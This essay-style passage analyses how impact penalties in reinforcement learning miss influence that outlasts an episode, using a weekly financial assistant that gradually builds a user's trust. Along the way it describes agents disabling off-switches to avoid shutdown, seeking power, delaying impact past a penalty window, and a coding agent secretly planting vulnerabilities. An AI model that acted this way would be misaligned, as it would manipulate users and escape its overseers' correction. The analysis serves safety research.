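# Episode boundaries and persistent memory as blind spots of impact penalties

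## Impact penalties and the episodes they are computed over

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own power over the world, more than its task needs. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Designers use the penalty to compensate for whatever they forgot to specify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, and nobody can list in advance every object it might damage.

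Suppose an assistant talks to the same user once a week, mostly about her money, and its designers do not want it to gain influence over her. They measure how much she relies on it at the start and end of each conversation, and they penalize any increase. In the first conversation, the assistant gives her a good tip, and her reliance barely changes. The tip works out a few days later, so she stops checking the figures herself and returns the next week more willing to follow the assistant's suggestions. The second conversation's baseline already includes this increase, so the penalty misses it. After forty weeks, she may hardly make a decision alone, even though no single conversation contained much of the change.

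The example is invented, but its setup is typical. Most impact penalties cover a single episode of interaction, so the effects they can measure depend on where that episode begins and ends.

### States, rewards and episodes

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, at each time step the agent observes the *state*, a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and the world moves to its next state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.996, a reward 100 steps away counts for about two thirds as much as the same reward now.

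An *episode* is a stretch of interaction that counts as one unit in training or use, such as one game or one conversation (the next section covers the word's other senses). When an episode of a simulated game ends, the program performs a *reset*, which puts the pieces back in their starting places for the next episode. A conversation with a person has no such reset, because the software can clear the chat window but the user keeps her memories and habits.

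### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalized reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state against which the agent's effect is measured. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of that deviation. A well-chosen β lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette, because the task reward is large and the agent has no other way to earn it, but keeps it from breaking a vase to save a few steps. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this form covers most proposals in the literature.

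The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem with this baseline in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent lowers its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. Because this kind of penalty also penalizes the agent for changes other people cause, it gives the agent a reason to interfere with what they do.

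An *inaction* baseline instead compares the current world with what it would be if the agent had done nothing since the episode began. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But suppose the belt carries a vase, and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

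*Stepwise inaction* compares the outcome of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase, when it lifts it, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, capturing effects that take several steps to appear also requires simulated continuations, called inaction rollouts.

Two of these baselines depend on the action of doing nothing, the *no-op*, which is sometimes a bad standard of safety. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The weekly assistant has a milder version of this problem, since not answering a worried user is hardly neutral. The starting-state and inaction baselines also go back only to the first state of the episode, and stepwise inaction goes back only one step. If each conversation is an episode,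 the baseline for week forty already includes the trust the user has built up over the previous thirty-nine weeks.

### Measuring the deviation

One could measure deviation by asking whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues found this too crude: after one irreversible act the answer is no, and the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Their replacement, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in reachable states:

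d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum is over all N possible states x, and R(s; x) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. Suppose there are ten states and the agent could have reached all of them from the baseline. If the agent pushes a crate into a corner where it can't be retrieved, and four states become unreachable, the deviation is 0.4. If a different push makes only one state unreachable, the deviation is 0.1, so the agent has a reason to prefer that push.

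Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, counted goals where Krakovna and colleagues had counted states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), supplies the agent with a set of auxiliary goals next to its real task and penalizes any change in how well the agent could pursue them. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best at goal i. Write ∅ for the no-op. Then

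PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the reward that the agent trains on is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The parameter λ weights the penalty, as β does. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a fraction of the total auxiliary value the agent could attain after a no-op. If two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 after a no-op, and 7 and 8 after some action, the penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 16. At λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.21.

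The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues used thirty randomly drawn goals by default and found that five were enough. They attribute this to the fact that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase or decrease together. A robot that wrecks a machine becomes worse at every goal that involves the machine, probably including the goal its designers should have specified.

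In the example, the 7 against 10 is a loss and the 8 against 6 is a gain. AUP penalizes both, whereas relative reachability, as defined above, penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues used the case of shutdown to show why an agent should also be penalized for becoming more able, even though a losses-only rule seems more sensible at first. Suppose that an agent will shortly be switched off if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve nothing, so its attainable value for every auxiliary goal falls to about zero. If it hides or disables the switch, all those values are higher than they would have been under inaction. A rule that counts only losses would not penalize this, but AUP would penalize it heavily because its formula takes the absolute value of the difference.

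Influence over a user is a gain in this sense, because an assistant whose user does whatever it suggests can bring about more than one whose user checks its suggestions. A penalty on lost options alone would miss this influence. But Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalizing gains also hinders improvements people would welcome.

In the test worlds of *Conservative Agency*, the agent could earn nothing for any auxiliary goal once the episode was over, so every Qᵢ dropped to zero at that point, regardless of what the agent might have been able to do afterwards. Reaching the goal square ended the episode and so removed all of the agent's attainable value. The penalty then equalled the scale, which made the net reward for success 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

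### Why penalize an agent's own power

Power is not harmful in itself, so a penalty on it needs a reason. Amodei and colleagues illustrated one with a cleaning robot. People would rather it did not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it does not intend to use the water there. The robot might be mistaken about what it will do, or its designers might be mistaken about the robot.

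A stronger reason is that designers need to be able to correct the agent. *Conservative Agency* treats reward specification as a repeated game in which designers write a reward function, watch how the agent behaves, and then fix the function. They can fix it only if the agent still lets them, and a very powerful agent has more ways to stop them.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also gives a theoretical argument that agents will tend to seek power without being told to. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by averaging how well an agent could do from a given state across many possible reward functions. If rewards fall at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in either of two states has 2/3, because it can pick the better one. The paper proves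 that in environments with certain symmetries, which many environments with a shutdown state have, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorem concerns optimal policies in a formal model, and the paper makes no claim about when large real systems would behave this way.

An older measure of power, *empowerment*, measures how much an agent's next n actions can determine the state that follows them. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains, so eight reachable states give three bits. An n-step empowerment penalty subtracts an amount proportional to this value. Here n is also a horizon. *Empowerment* (2013) notes that the one-step measure gives an agent in a room with walls one step away as much power as an agent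 in an open field. But if n is large enough, the agent can reach nearly every state from any other, and the measure no longer distinguishes between states, as *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes.

Amodei and colleagues, who first suggested penalizing empowerment, also listed problems with the idea. A button that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent has maximum empowerment if a bystander writes down everything it does, even if this has almost no impact. An agent could also reduce its empowerment by smashing a vase now, which removes the option of smashing it later.

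### Tests in small worlds, and the position in 2026

The evidence that these penalties work comes mostly from small simulated gridworlds. *Conservative Agency* used five of them, with episodes of at most twenty steps. The full version of AUP passed all five. The stripped-down versions failed about where the theory predicts. Relative reachability and the loss-only version of AUP both disabled the off-switch, and AUP with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. Krakovna and colleagues said that exact relative reachability is intractable beyond such worlds because it requires computing the reachability of every state from every other.

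Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced a harder environment, a grid game where patterns of living cells grow and collapse by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. They scored side effects by comparing the board at the end of the episode with the board that would have evolved had the agent done nothing, and noted that this comparison makes most sense at an episode's end. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an unpenalized agent. On another task, AUP removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving.

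That is a real advance on five toy levels, but the game still starts afresh each time, and no inhabitant remembers the previous episode. Turner (2022) says that his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which collects much of this work, does not offer a reliable way to prevent power-seeking. People may also be harder to model than grids. Lindner and colleagues warned that where small perturbations have large effects, every action leads to a state far from the no-op baseline, so the designer must choose between an agent that does nothing and a penalty too weak to matter. Conversation could easily be such a setting.

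Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the form of the impact penalty but changes what it measures. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a rate of harm, measured against a reference action. *RLVP* (2026) penalizes breaches of checkable rules rather than impact in general, and reports that agents trained on the penalty alone ended up completing no tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest to AUP. Overman and Bayati object that AUP needs an optimal value function for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to set λ, and gives no guarantee about the rate of violations. In their version, scores from weaker AI overseers replace the auxiliary goals, and λ rises after a harmful choice and falls after safe ones.

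The method was tested on 300 real software issues, with a coding agent that had secret instructions on half of them to plant a vulnerability in its most thorough patch. Without a penalty, 55% of the chosen patches contained a vulnerability and 29% solved the issue. With a penalty and a target rate of 5%, 5.0% contained a vulnerability and 14.3% solved the issue, about half the share solved without the penalty. The penalty is computed for one choice at a time, from how far the overseers' scores for that choice differ from their scores for a cautious alternative.

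Other recent authors doubt that the agent's own abilities are the right thing to measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that AUP and relative reachability measure which options an action closes off for the agent, not what people can still do, and proposes an objective based on human power instead. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that AUP protects the agent's own options. The difference matters for the weekly user, who could lose the habit of checking figures without the assistant gaining much new ability.

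*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is even closer to her situation because it studies how a person can lose control through an AI system's advice. It attributes part of the disagreement over what counts as seeking power to the choice of time horizon. The user with the good tip has lost almost no control after one conversation, but may have lost a good deal over forty weeks.

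## Where an episode ends: three different boundaries

Whether the user's forty weeks make up one episode or forty depends on how "episode" is defined. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) studies whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He found that online sources mostly define an episode as the states between an initial state and a terminal state, without saying how to choose those two. He therefore distinguishes the period that designers call an episode from the period whose results shape the model's training. An impact penalty has its own boundary, which may differ from both.

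### The intuitive episode

Carlsmith describes the *intuitive episode* as "a natural-seeming temporal unit that you give reward at the end of" and that you have decided to call an episode. It might be one game for a chess-playing AI, or one conversation for a chatbot that learns from users' ratings.

Designers usually have some reason for their choice. The reward may arrive at the end of the unit, the environment may reset there, or the model may have no obvious way to affect one unit by what it does in another. All three reasons hold for chess, but only the first holds for the weekly assistant, whose user remembers last week's advice. Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym, a set of test environments for reinforcement learning, has said that episode boundaries are permeable and will probably become obsolete, though he holds this view weakly.

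The choice of episode boundary can also be misleading. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In transformers, the design behind most language models, what the model computes at one token also feeds into its predictions of later ones, so training adjusts that computation to improve both the next prediction and later ones. Carlsmith points out that it would therefore be wrong to treat each prediction as an episode and conclude that training never pushes the model to prepare for later text.

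### The incentivized episode

Carlsmith defines the *incentivized episode*, for a model that acts at time t₁, as the stretch of time from t₁ onwards that training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". He adds that, by definition, training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences after this episode ends.

The definition depends on how training changes a model. The training program computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it scores better, and then applies them. Suppose the model acts at t₁, collects some gold coins at t₅, and receives an update at t₆ that depends on how many coins it collected. The update is *causally sensitive* to what happened at t₅. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, 2023, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update could respond to anything later.

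Six months is only the upper limit. If the program counts the coins after ten minutes and ignores any that the model collects later, the incentivized episode is ten minutes, however long training lasts. The model might still learn the goal of collecting coins for all time, since a model with that goal could earn just as much reward in the first ten minutes. But a model that ignored everything after the tenth minute would lose no reward.

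### The penalty window

An impact penalty's *penalty window* is the span of time whose consequences enter the penalty. The window is one game for SafeLife's comparison of final boards. It is a single step for stepwise inaction without an inaction rollout, and each rollout step lengthens it. AUP's window starts at the agent's action and extends as far as the auxiliary Q-values do, which was to the end of the episode in the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*.

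Those Q-values estimate what the agent could achieve later, so a penalty window can include events that haven't happened yet. Carlsmith restricts the incentivized episode to consequences that occur before the update, so a penalty with good forecasts could cover a longer period. Most published penalties still cover only the intuitive episode.

### A user who comes back

Suppose the weekly assistant is still in training and the user rates each conversation when it ends. The intuitive episode is one conversation, and so is the penalty window if the designers measure her reliance only at the start and end of each conversation. If each rating affects only the replies in its own conversation, the incentivized episode is also one conversation, and all three boundaries coincide. If the developer instead adds up her ratings over three months and credits every reply with the total, the incentivized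 episode grows to as much as three months, while the intuitive episode and the penalty window remain one conversation long.

Even when each conversation is rated separately, a user who received a good tip in week one will probably rate week five more generously, so the update after week five responds indirectly to what the assistant did in week one. But that update reinforces the week-five replies and gives the earlier tip no extra credit. The incentivized episode is therefore one conversation only if "causally sensitive" means that the update credits an action with its consequence, not just that the consequence affects some later gradient.

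Carlsmith thinks that at least some reinforcement learning algorithms ignore reward from later episodes, perhaps by default, even when the model could give up reward now to get more later. He calls his understanding hazy and recommends examining each training process closely and running experiments. His caution is reasonable, because some algorithms of this kind have still learned to give up present reward for reward in later episodes.

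### A rater who predicts

In Carlsmith's hardest case, a company wants a model to maximize the company's long-term profit. The company can't wait years for each update, so a person immediately rewards the model for actions that seem likely to be profitable.

Suppose the model proposes a pricing plan at t₁, the rater predicts its effect on profit at t₂, training updates the model at t₃, and the money comes in at t₅. The intuitive episode is one proposal. The incentivized episode ends by t₃, because Carlsmith chooses not to count sensitivity that depends on predicted effects. If the penalty compares the state of the company before and after the proposal, the period it covers also ends by t₃.

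So the three boundaries roughly agree, yet training may favor a model that plans years ahead. If the rater judges well enough, the policy that gets the most reward may be one that really pursues long-term profit, though the model might instead learn only to please the rater. With a perfect rater, the updates would be the same as if the company had waited for the accounts, although by this definition the incentivized episode would be years shorter when the rater is used. Carlsmith concedes that in this case it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer-term goal. He still classes the goal as "beyond-episode", and admits that a precise definition may be tricky.

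The weekly assistant could easily end up in this position. If raters prefer replies that seem likely to bring a user back next month, training favors replies that bring users back, even if nobody checks whether they return. A penalty could also use raters' predictions. If raters estimated how much the user would depend on the assistant in a year, and the penalty included that estimate, the penalty window would be much longer than the incentivized episode. The penalty's usefulness would depend on how well people can predict dependence from a single conversation.

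### Training on a whole series

Some training deliberately rewards a series of episodes together. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent learns to adapt to unfamiliar environments by remembering what happened in earlier attempts. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe the standard arrangement. The agent plays episodes τ₁ to τₙ in a new environment, such as a maze it has never seen. Each episode begins from a new starting state, but the agent keeps its memory. If G(τᵢ) is the total reward from episode i, one family of methods trains the agent to maximize

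G(τ₁) + G(τ₂) + … + G(τₙ)

and another family counts only G(τₙ), the reward from the last episode. The intuitive episode is one attempt at the maze, while the incentivized episode is the series. A penalty that starts afresh with each attempt would have a window of one attempt, so it would line up with the intuitive episode and fall short of the incentivized one. When only the last episode counts, the mismatch is extreme, because everything the agent does before then pays off only through its effect on the end.

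Yet rewarding the whole series doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to plan across it. Norman and Clune found that leading methods often fail when an agent has to give up early reward to get more later. In an invented example, an agent has ten episodes and pulls one of five levers in each. The first lever always gives a reward of 5. Of the other four, one always gives 9 and the rest give 1, but the agent must find out which one gives 9. If it pulls only the first lever, it gets 50 in total. If it tries each of the other four once, it gets 12 from those episodes, then 54 from pulling the best lever in the remaining six, for a total of 66.

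But an untrained agent doesn't know how to use what it has found. If it tries the four levers and then pulls at random, it can expect a reward of only about 32. Training therefore teaches it to stop exploring, and an agent that never explores gets no practice at using discoveries. In Norman and Clune's own lever task, a standard method called RL² averaged a total reward of 56.1, while their method averaged 127.7.

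To fix this, they trained two policies. One was trained to earn as much as possible in the current episode. The other was trained to explore, and its episode counted as a success only if the first policy then earned more than it had so far, so the exploring policy was not rewarded for earning anything in its own episode. After training, they ran the exploring policy for a fixed number of episodes, then used the first policy to exploit what the agent had learned in the rest.

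This result exposes a gap in the definition of the incentivized episode. In the lever example, the updates respond to all ten episodes, so the incentivized episode is the whole series by the test of causal sensitivity. But early in training, the updates punish the agent for exploring, which it would need to do to maximize the total, so the phrase "actively punishes the model for not optimizing" describes the series badly at that stage. Similarly, if the assistant's incentivized episode were three months long, that would show only that three months of results can affect its training. The assistant might still learn only to please the user today.

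### Is the incentivized episode a confused concept?

In the only comment under Carlsmith's section on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that it is, and that some of Carlsmith's conclusions are therefore invalid. Nobody has replied to the comment.

The argument starts from the claim that we can know "by definition" where training stops pressuring a model to care. According to the commenter, we know by definition only that events after training ends have no influence on training. Within training, we can identify the stretch that creates the incentives, which the commenter would rather call the "incentivizing episode", but we can't infer from it what the model has an incentive to care about.

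The commenter supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers pick any time t and reward the model for behavior that suggests it cares about what happens after t. Or suppose they have superb tools for inspecting the model's internals and reward whatever patterns amount to such caring. Every reward arrives before t, so by Carlsmith's definition this training does not directly pressure the model to care about later events, even though the researchers designed it to do so. The commenter concludes that the definition is misleading at best.

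The commenter also thinks the word "directly" adds nothing useful. Someone who keeps a number x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two they were adjusting. Similarly, training on behavior inside an episode can reliably change behavior outside it, and the robustness of the correlation is what matters. Good performance will rarely require a goal that extends beyond the episode, but it may often make one more likely, which the commenter also counts as pressure.

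The commenter mainly criticizes Carlsmith's discussion of why models might not develop such goals on their own. The most salient reason Carlsmith gives is that, by definition, training doesn't directly pressure models to have them. The commenter calls this false as a general claim, but allows that the wider argument may suffer only slightly, since "this can't happen" might only have to become "this is rare".

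The objection defeats that inference. Carlsmith had already partly conceded the point with the profit example, and no one can predict from a definition what a model will learn. But the objection doesn't refute the boundary itself. If the program stops counting coins after ten minutes, a coin from the fifteenth minute has no effect on the update, whatever goal the model has learned. The incentivized episode still correctly identifies which consequences can earn an action credit in training, and that is the part of the concept an impact penalty needs.

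### Two mismatches

The penalty window can be shorter than the incentivized episode. Suppose the developer credits each reply with the user's ratings over ten conversations. In the first conversation, the assistant can give a reply that lowers that conversation's rating by one point but leads her to trust it more by the following week. This adds half a point to each of the nine later ratings, for a net gain of 3.5 points. If her trust grows only between conversations, a penalty on the change within each conversation is zero in all ten. Training therefore rewards this influence on the user, and raising λ, the weight on the penalty, makes no difference because λ multiplies zero.

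Effects can outlast the penalty window even when the window matches the incentivized episode exactly. If each rating affects only its own conversation, the trust the user brings back next week neither raises nor lowers the assistant's reward. The reward also leaves out the user's habit of checking her own figures, just as the box-moving robot's reward leaves out the vase in its path.

The two problems need different fixes. Crediting each reply with a single conversation's rating would remove the 3.5-point gain, but it would not address side effects that never earned a reward. To address those, either the penalty must cover the weeks between conversations or the effects must end when the conversation does. A developer can end a memory store's effects by deleting it when the conversation ends, but has no such way to end effects on a person's habits.

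## How a penalty misses influence that outlasts the episode

There are five ways an impact penalty can miss the trust that a user brings back next week, and fixing one often leaves the others in place. An example with invented numbers helps to separate them. In this example, the weekly user's *trust* is the chance that she does what the assistant asks. It starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.05 with each conversation, so it reaches 0.80 after twelve. The assistant makes at most one request per conversation, and any gain in trust lasts. The next section looks at how trust builds up in real users.

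To penalize this influence, the designers give the assistant one auxiliary goal, as in AUP, with a reward of 1 each time the user carries out a request. Each conversation contains one request, so the assistant's maximum expected reward for this goal in a conversation equals the user's trust at that point. The designers also limit the change in this value to 0.10 per conversation. Over twelve conversations, the value changes by 0.60.

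### Values that stop when the episode stops

In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, every auxiliary value dropped to zero when the episode ended, so the state of the world after the episode couldn't affect the penalty. Suppose the assistant can end a conversation with one of two replies. One leaves the user's trust at 0.20, and the other will raise it to 0.25 by the following week. The auxiliary value is zero after either reply, so both receive the same penalty.

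If trust changes only after each conversation ends, the penalty for building trust is 0 in all twelve conversations.

Whether zero is the right value depends on why the episode ended. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate endings that belong to the task from time limits that designers impose for convenience. A walking robot that falls over has reached a real end. If the program merely stops it after 300 steps, it could have kept walking and earning reward. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of a state by moving the estimate towards a target y, built from the latest reward r and the current estimate v̂(s′) for the next state:

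y = r, at a true ending

y = r + γ · v̂(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out

Pardo and colleagues say that using the first formula at time limits is a common mistake. They call their correction *partial-episode bootstrapping*, where bootstrapping means building one estimate from another.

Their experiments show how much an agent's behavior can depend on this choice. In one simulation, a one-legged robot earned more reward the further it travelled. An agent that could observe how much time remained learned to jump forward and fall just as time ran out, because a fall after the end did not reduce its reward. Another agent trained in episodes of 200 steps, but its value estimates continued past the limit. It learned to hop for at least a million steps.

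In a small example called the Last Moment problem, an agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. An agent that knows the time limit should wait until the last step and then jump. This is the best policy for the episode, but it would be terrible if the world carried on.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the same correction improved results significantly, especially for two other simulated walkers, and said that researchers often overlook or fail to document how their episodes end. Gym, a popular toolkit for such experiments, enforced an ending at every time limit by default, and Pardo and colleagues had to remove the component that did this. A penalty built from learned values could therefore have a short window because of a software default that nobody considered.

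For a user who returns, the end of a conversation is more like a time limit than a fall. Suppose the auxiliary value covered all later conversations, with a discount of 0.9 per conversation. A trust level of 0.20 would then be worth

0.20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.20 × 9 = 1.80

and a level of 0.25 would be worth 2.25. The first conversation's penalty would be the difference, 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, which is four and a half times the limit. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that gains last. If the user returned with the full extra 0.05 but lost half of what remained after each later conversation, the penalty would be only about 0.08, which is within the limit.

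Partial-episode bootstrapping would not produce the 0.45 by itself. In Pardo and colleagues' method, the agent never experiences a transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next, so it estimates what would have happened if the same episode had continued. A few more messages in the same chat would not include the days in which a tip works out and the user comes to trust the assistant more. The method also needs reliable predictions, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states, which here would mean learning from conversations with users who already trust the assistant to different degrees.

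A developer would also have to extend only the auxiliary values, because extending the task reward estimates too would lengthen the incentivized episode and give the assistant a new reason to build trust.

Some penalties depend only on where the agent leaves the world. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proved that the size of their penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. One way to get this property is to penalize each increase in the distance D from some reference state and refund each decrease. The intermediate terms then cancel:

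[D(s₁) − D(s₀)] + [D(s₂) − D(s₁)] + … + [D(s_T) − D(s_T₋₁)] = D(s_T) − D(s₀)

Under such a rule, a robot that moves a chair to clean under it and then puts it back incurs no overall penalty. *All's Well That Ends Well* reports that its penalties prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while still letting agents complete their tasks. But s_T is the last state of the episode, so D(s_T) doesn't include a later rise in the user's trust unless the distance measure contains a forecast.

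A cut-off can also give an agent a reason to delay its impact. Turner first proposed AUP in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. In that version, the agent plans over a long but limited period called an epoch, and the decision rule resets with each new epoch. Turner listed as a flaw that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the epoch's end approaches, and asked to what extent agents would wait until then to act. The post also lists *impact shunting*, in which an agent uses some mechanism to delay its impact until after the epoch.

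This can happen without a deliberate plan. Suppose two replies get the same rating and each raises the user's trust by 0.05, one during the chat and the other a few days later. With a penalty weight of 1, the reply with the immediate effect loses 0.05 of its reward and the reply with the delayed effect loses nothing. Training therefore favors the reply with the delayed effect, so a penalty meant to reduce influence could push some of it outside the window.

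Turner proposes to counter shunting and similar tricks with *intent verification*, which penalizes any action that does not make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This could catch an agent that takes a detour to build a delaying device, but probably not the weekly assistant, because giving a good tip is part of its task.

### Effects that arrive late

A penalty can miss delayed effects even when they fall inside the episode. Turner and colleagues built a test called Correction, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square but shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. It can't reach the goal in time without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

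To see why this is hard for AUP, take a single auxiliary goal that pays 1 for every step on which the agent is running. If the agent disables the switch at step 1, it can collect

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is 250 at γ = 0.996. An agent that shuts down collects almost nothing, so one would expect a penalty of about 250. However, the Q-value of doing nothing at step 1 assumes that the agent does its best at the auxiliary goal from step 2 onwards, and the best way to keep running is to disable the switch at step 2. Turner and colleagues therefore put this value at γ / (1 − γ), or 249, the same stream of reward one step later. The penalty is 1. After dividing by the scale, which is 249 here, and applying the default λ of 0.67, disabling the switch costs the agent less than 0.003 of reward.

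The experiment confirmed this. *Model-free* AUP, which learns its values from experience rather than using a model to simulate the future, left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that setting, completing the task is never worth the penalty.

Inaction rollouts fixed the problem. The full version of AUP used a perfect model of the gridworld to simulate two futures. In one, the agent disabled the switch and then did nothing until step 9, and in the other it did nothing throughout. AUP compared the auxiliary values at the end of each. The agent was still running in the first future and had shut down in the second, so the penalty was large, and the agent accepted shutdown. The length of the rollout made little difference as long as it covered the relevant events.

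Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent puts the vase on the belt, and two steps later it falls off the end and breaks. Stepwise inaction alone adds no penalty for the breakage, because the vase is still intact right after the agent's action, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing at the latest step would not have saved it. Inaction rollouts compare the simulated future after the action with the one after a no-op. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty for putting it on the belt includes the breakage.

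Krakovna and colleagues object to comparing the two futures at only one later step, as Turner and colleagues did, because this misses anything that happens after that step. They instead average over the whole rollout. If V(s) is the value of a state for some auxiliary goal, and s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k steps of doing nothing, the *rollout value* is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(s⁽ᵏ⁾), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

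The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. If a difference between the two futures appears at step k and then remains, its total weight is γᵏ, so later effects count less. At γ = 0.99, an effect that starts after 2 steps keeps 98% of its full weight, and one that starts after 200 steps keeps about 13%. Krakovna and colleagues could compute this recursively only in deterministic environments, and their experiments also relied on a perfect model.

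The tip that works out a few days later resembles the vase on the belt. If the rollout ends with the conversation, trust is 0.20 in both simulated futures, and the penalty is 0. If the rollout continues for a week in which the assistant sends no messages, trust is 0.25 in one future and 0.20 in the other, and the penalty is 0.05. But the longer rollout requires simulating the user's week, including how the tip turns out and what she concludes from it. A perfect model is easy to supply for a small grid, but nobody has one for a person, and an error of a few hundredths in the predicted trust would be as large as the effect.

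The rollout must also let the user react. Designers have considered leaving people's reactions out of the penalty so that the agent has no reason to stop people from doing things. A comment on the post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* warns that such a penalty gives the agent an incentive to produce its effects through people. Trust is a reaction to what the assistant does, so a simulation that keeps the user's responses the same in both futures can't show any increase in trust, however long it runs.

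### Influence that nobody has used yet

Suppose the designers now have a good model of the user and run the rollout for several months, comparing a future in which the assistant gave the tip and then fell silent with one in which it said nothing. Apart from what the tip itself changed, the user's accounts and purchases may look the same in both, because her greater trust matters only when the assistant asks for something. A penalty that compares what actually happens under continued inaction could miss this influence entirely. SafeLife measures impact this way when it compares final boards.

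AUP instead estimates how much the agent could achieve if it started acting again at the end of each simulated future. *Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates the difference with money, distinguishing how many dollars someone has now from how many more they could get within a year if they acted optimally. The assistant could expect 0.25 from its next request in one future and 0.20 in the other, so AUP detects the difference of 0.05 even though the assistant has made no request.

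The 2018 post also includes a theorem that if an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, it also changes how well the agent can achieve at least one other goal. So if the user's trust is useful to the assistant, a change in that trust should also affect how well the assistant can achieve some other goal. But the theorem considers all computable goals, and any practical penalty uses only a few. Random goals worked in gridworlds, where most of them depend on the same few squares and objects. A random goal defined over the text of a chat might have nothing to do with whether the user will move her savings. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few auxiliary goals with some relevance to the task would be enough in environments that the agent can only partly observe. For the weekly assistant, at least one of those goals would have to depend on what the user does.

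The assistant would also need to learn what it could achieve by asking. In *Conservative Agency*, agents learned their auxiliary values by acting at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly following their learned policy for another 2,000. If an assistant never asked its users for anything during training, it would have no data about how often they comply, so its value estimates could be the same at every level of trust. It could get that data by making random requests of real people, but that would hardly be acceptable.

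The assumption of one request per conversation also matters. If the assistant could ask as often as it liked, and each request had an independent chance of success, the user would eventually agree with probability 1, whether her trust was 0.20 or 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues tested an undiscounted version of reachability, which measures only the chance that the agent ever reaches a state. That version would show no difference between the two levels of trust. A discounted version would show one, because the assistant would need fewer attempts on average at the higher level.

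### Measures that count only losses

Even a penalty that detects the change in what the assistant could achieve may ignore it because it is a gain. A loss-only measure gives

max(0.20 − 0.25, 0) = 0

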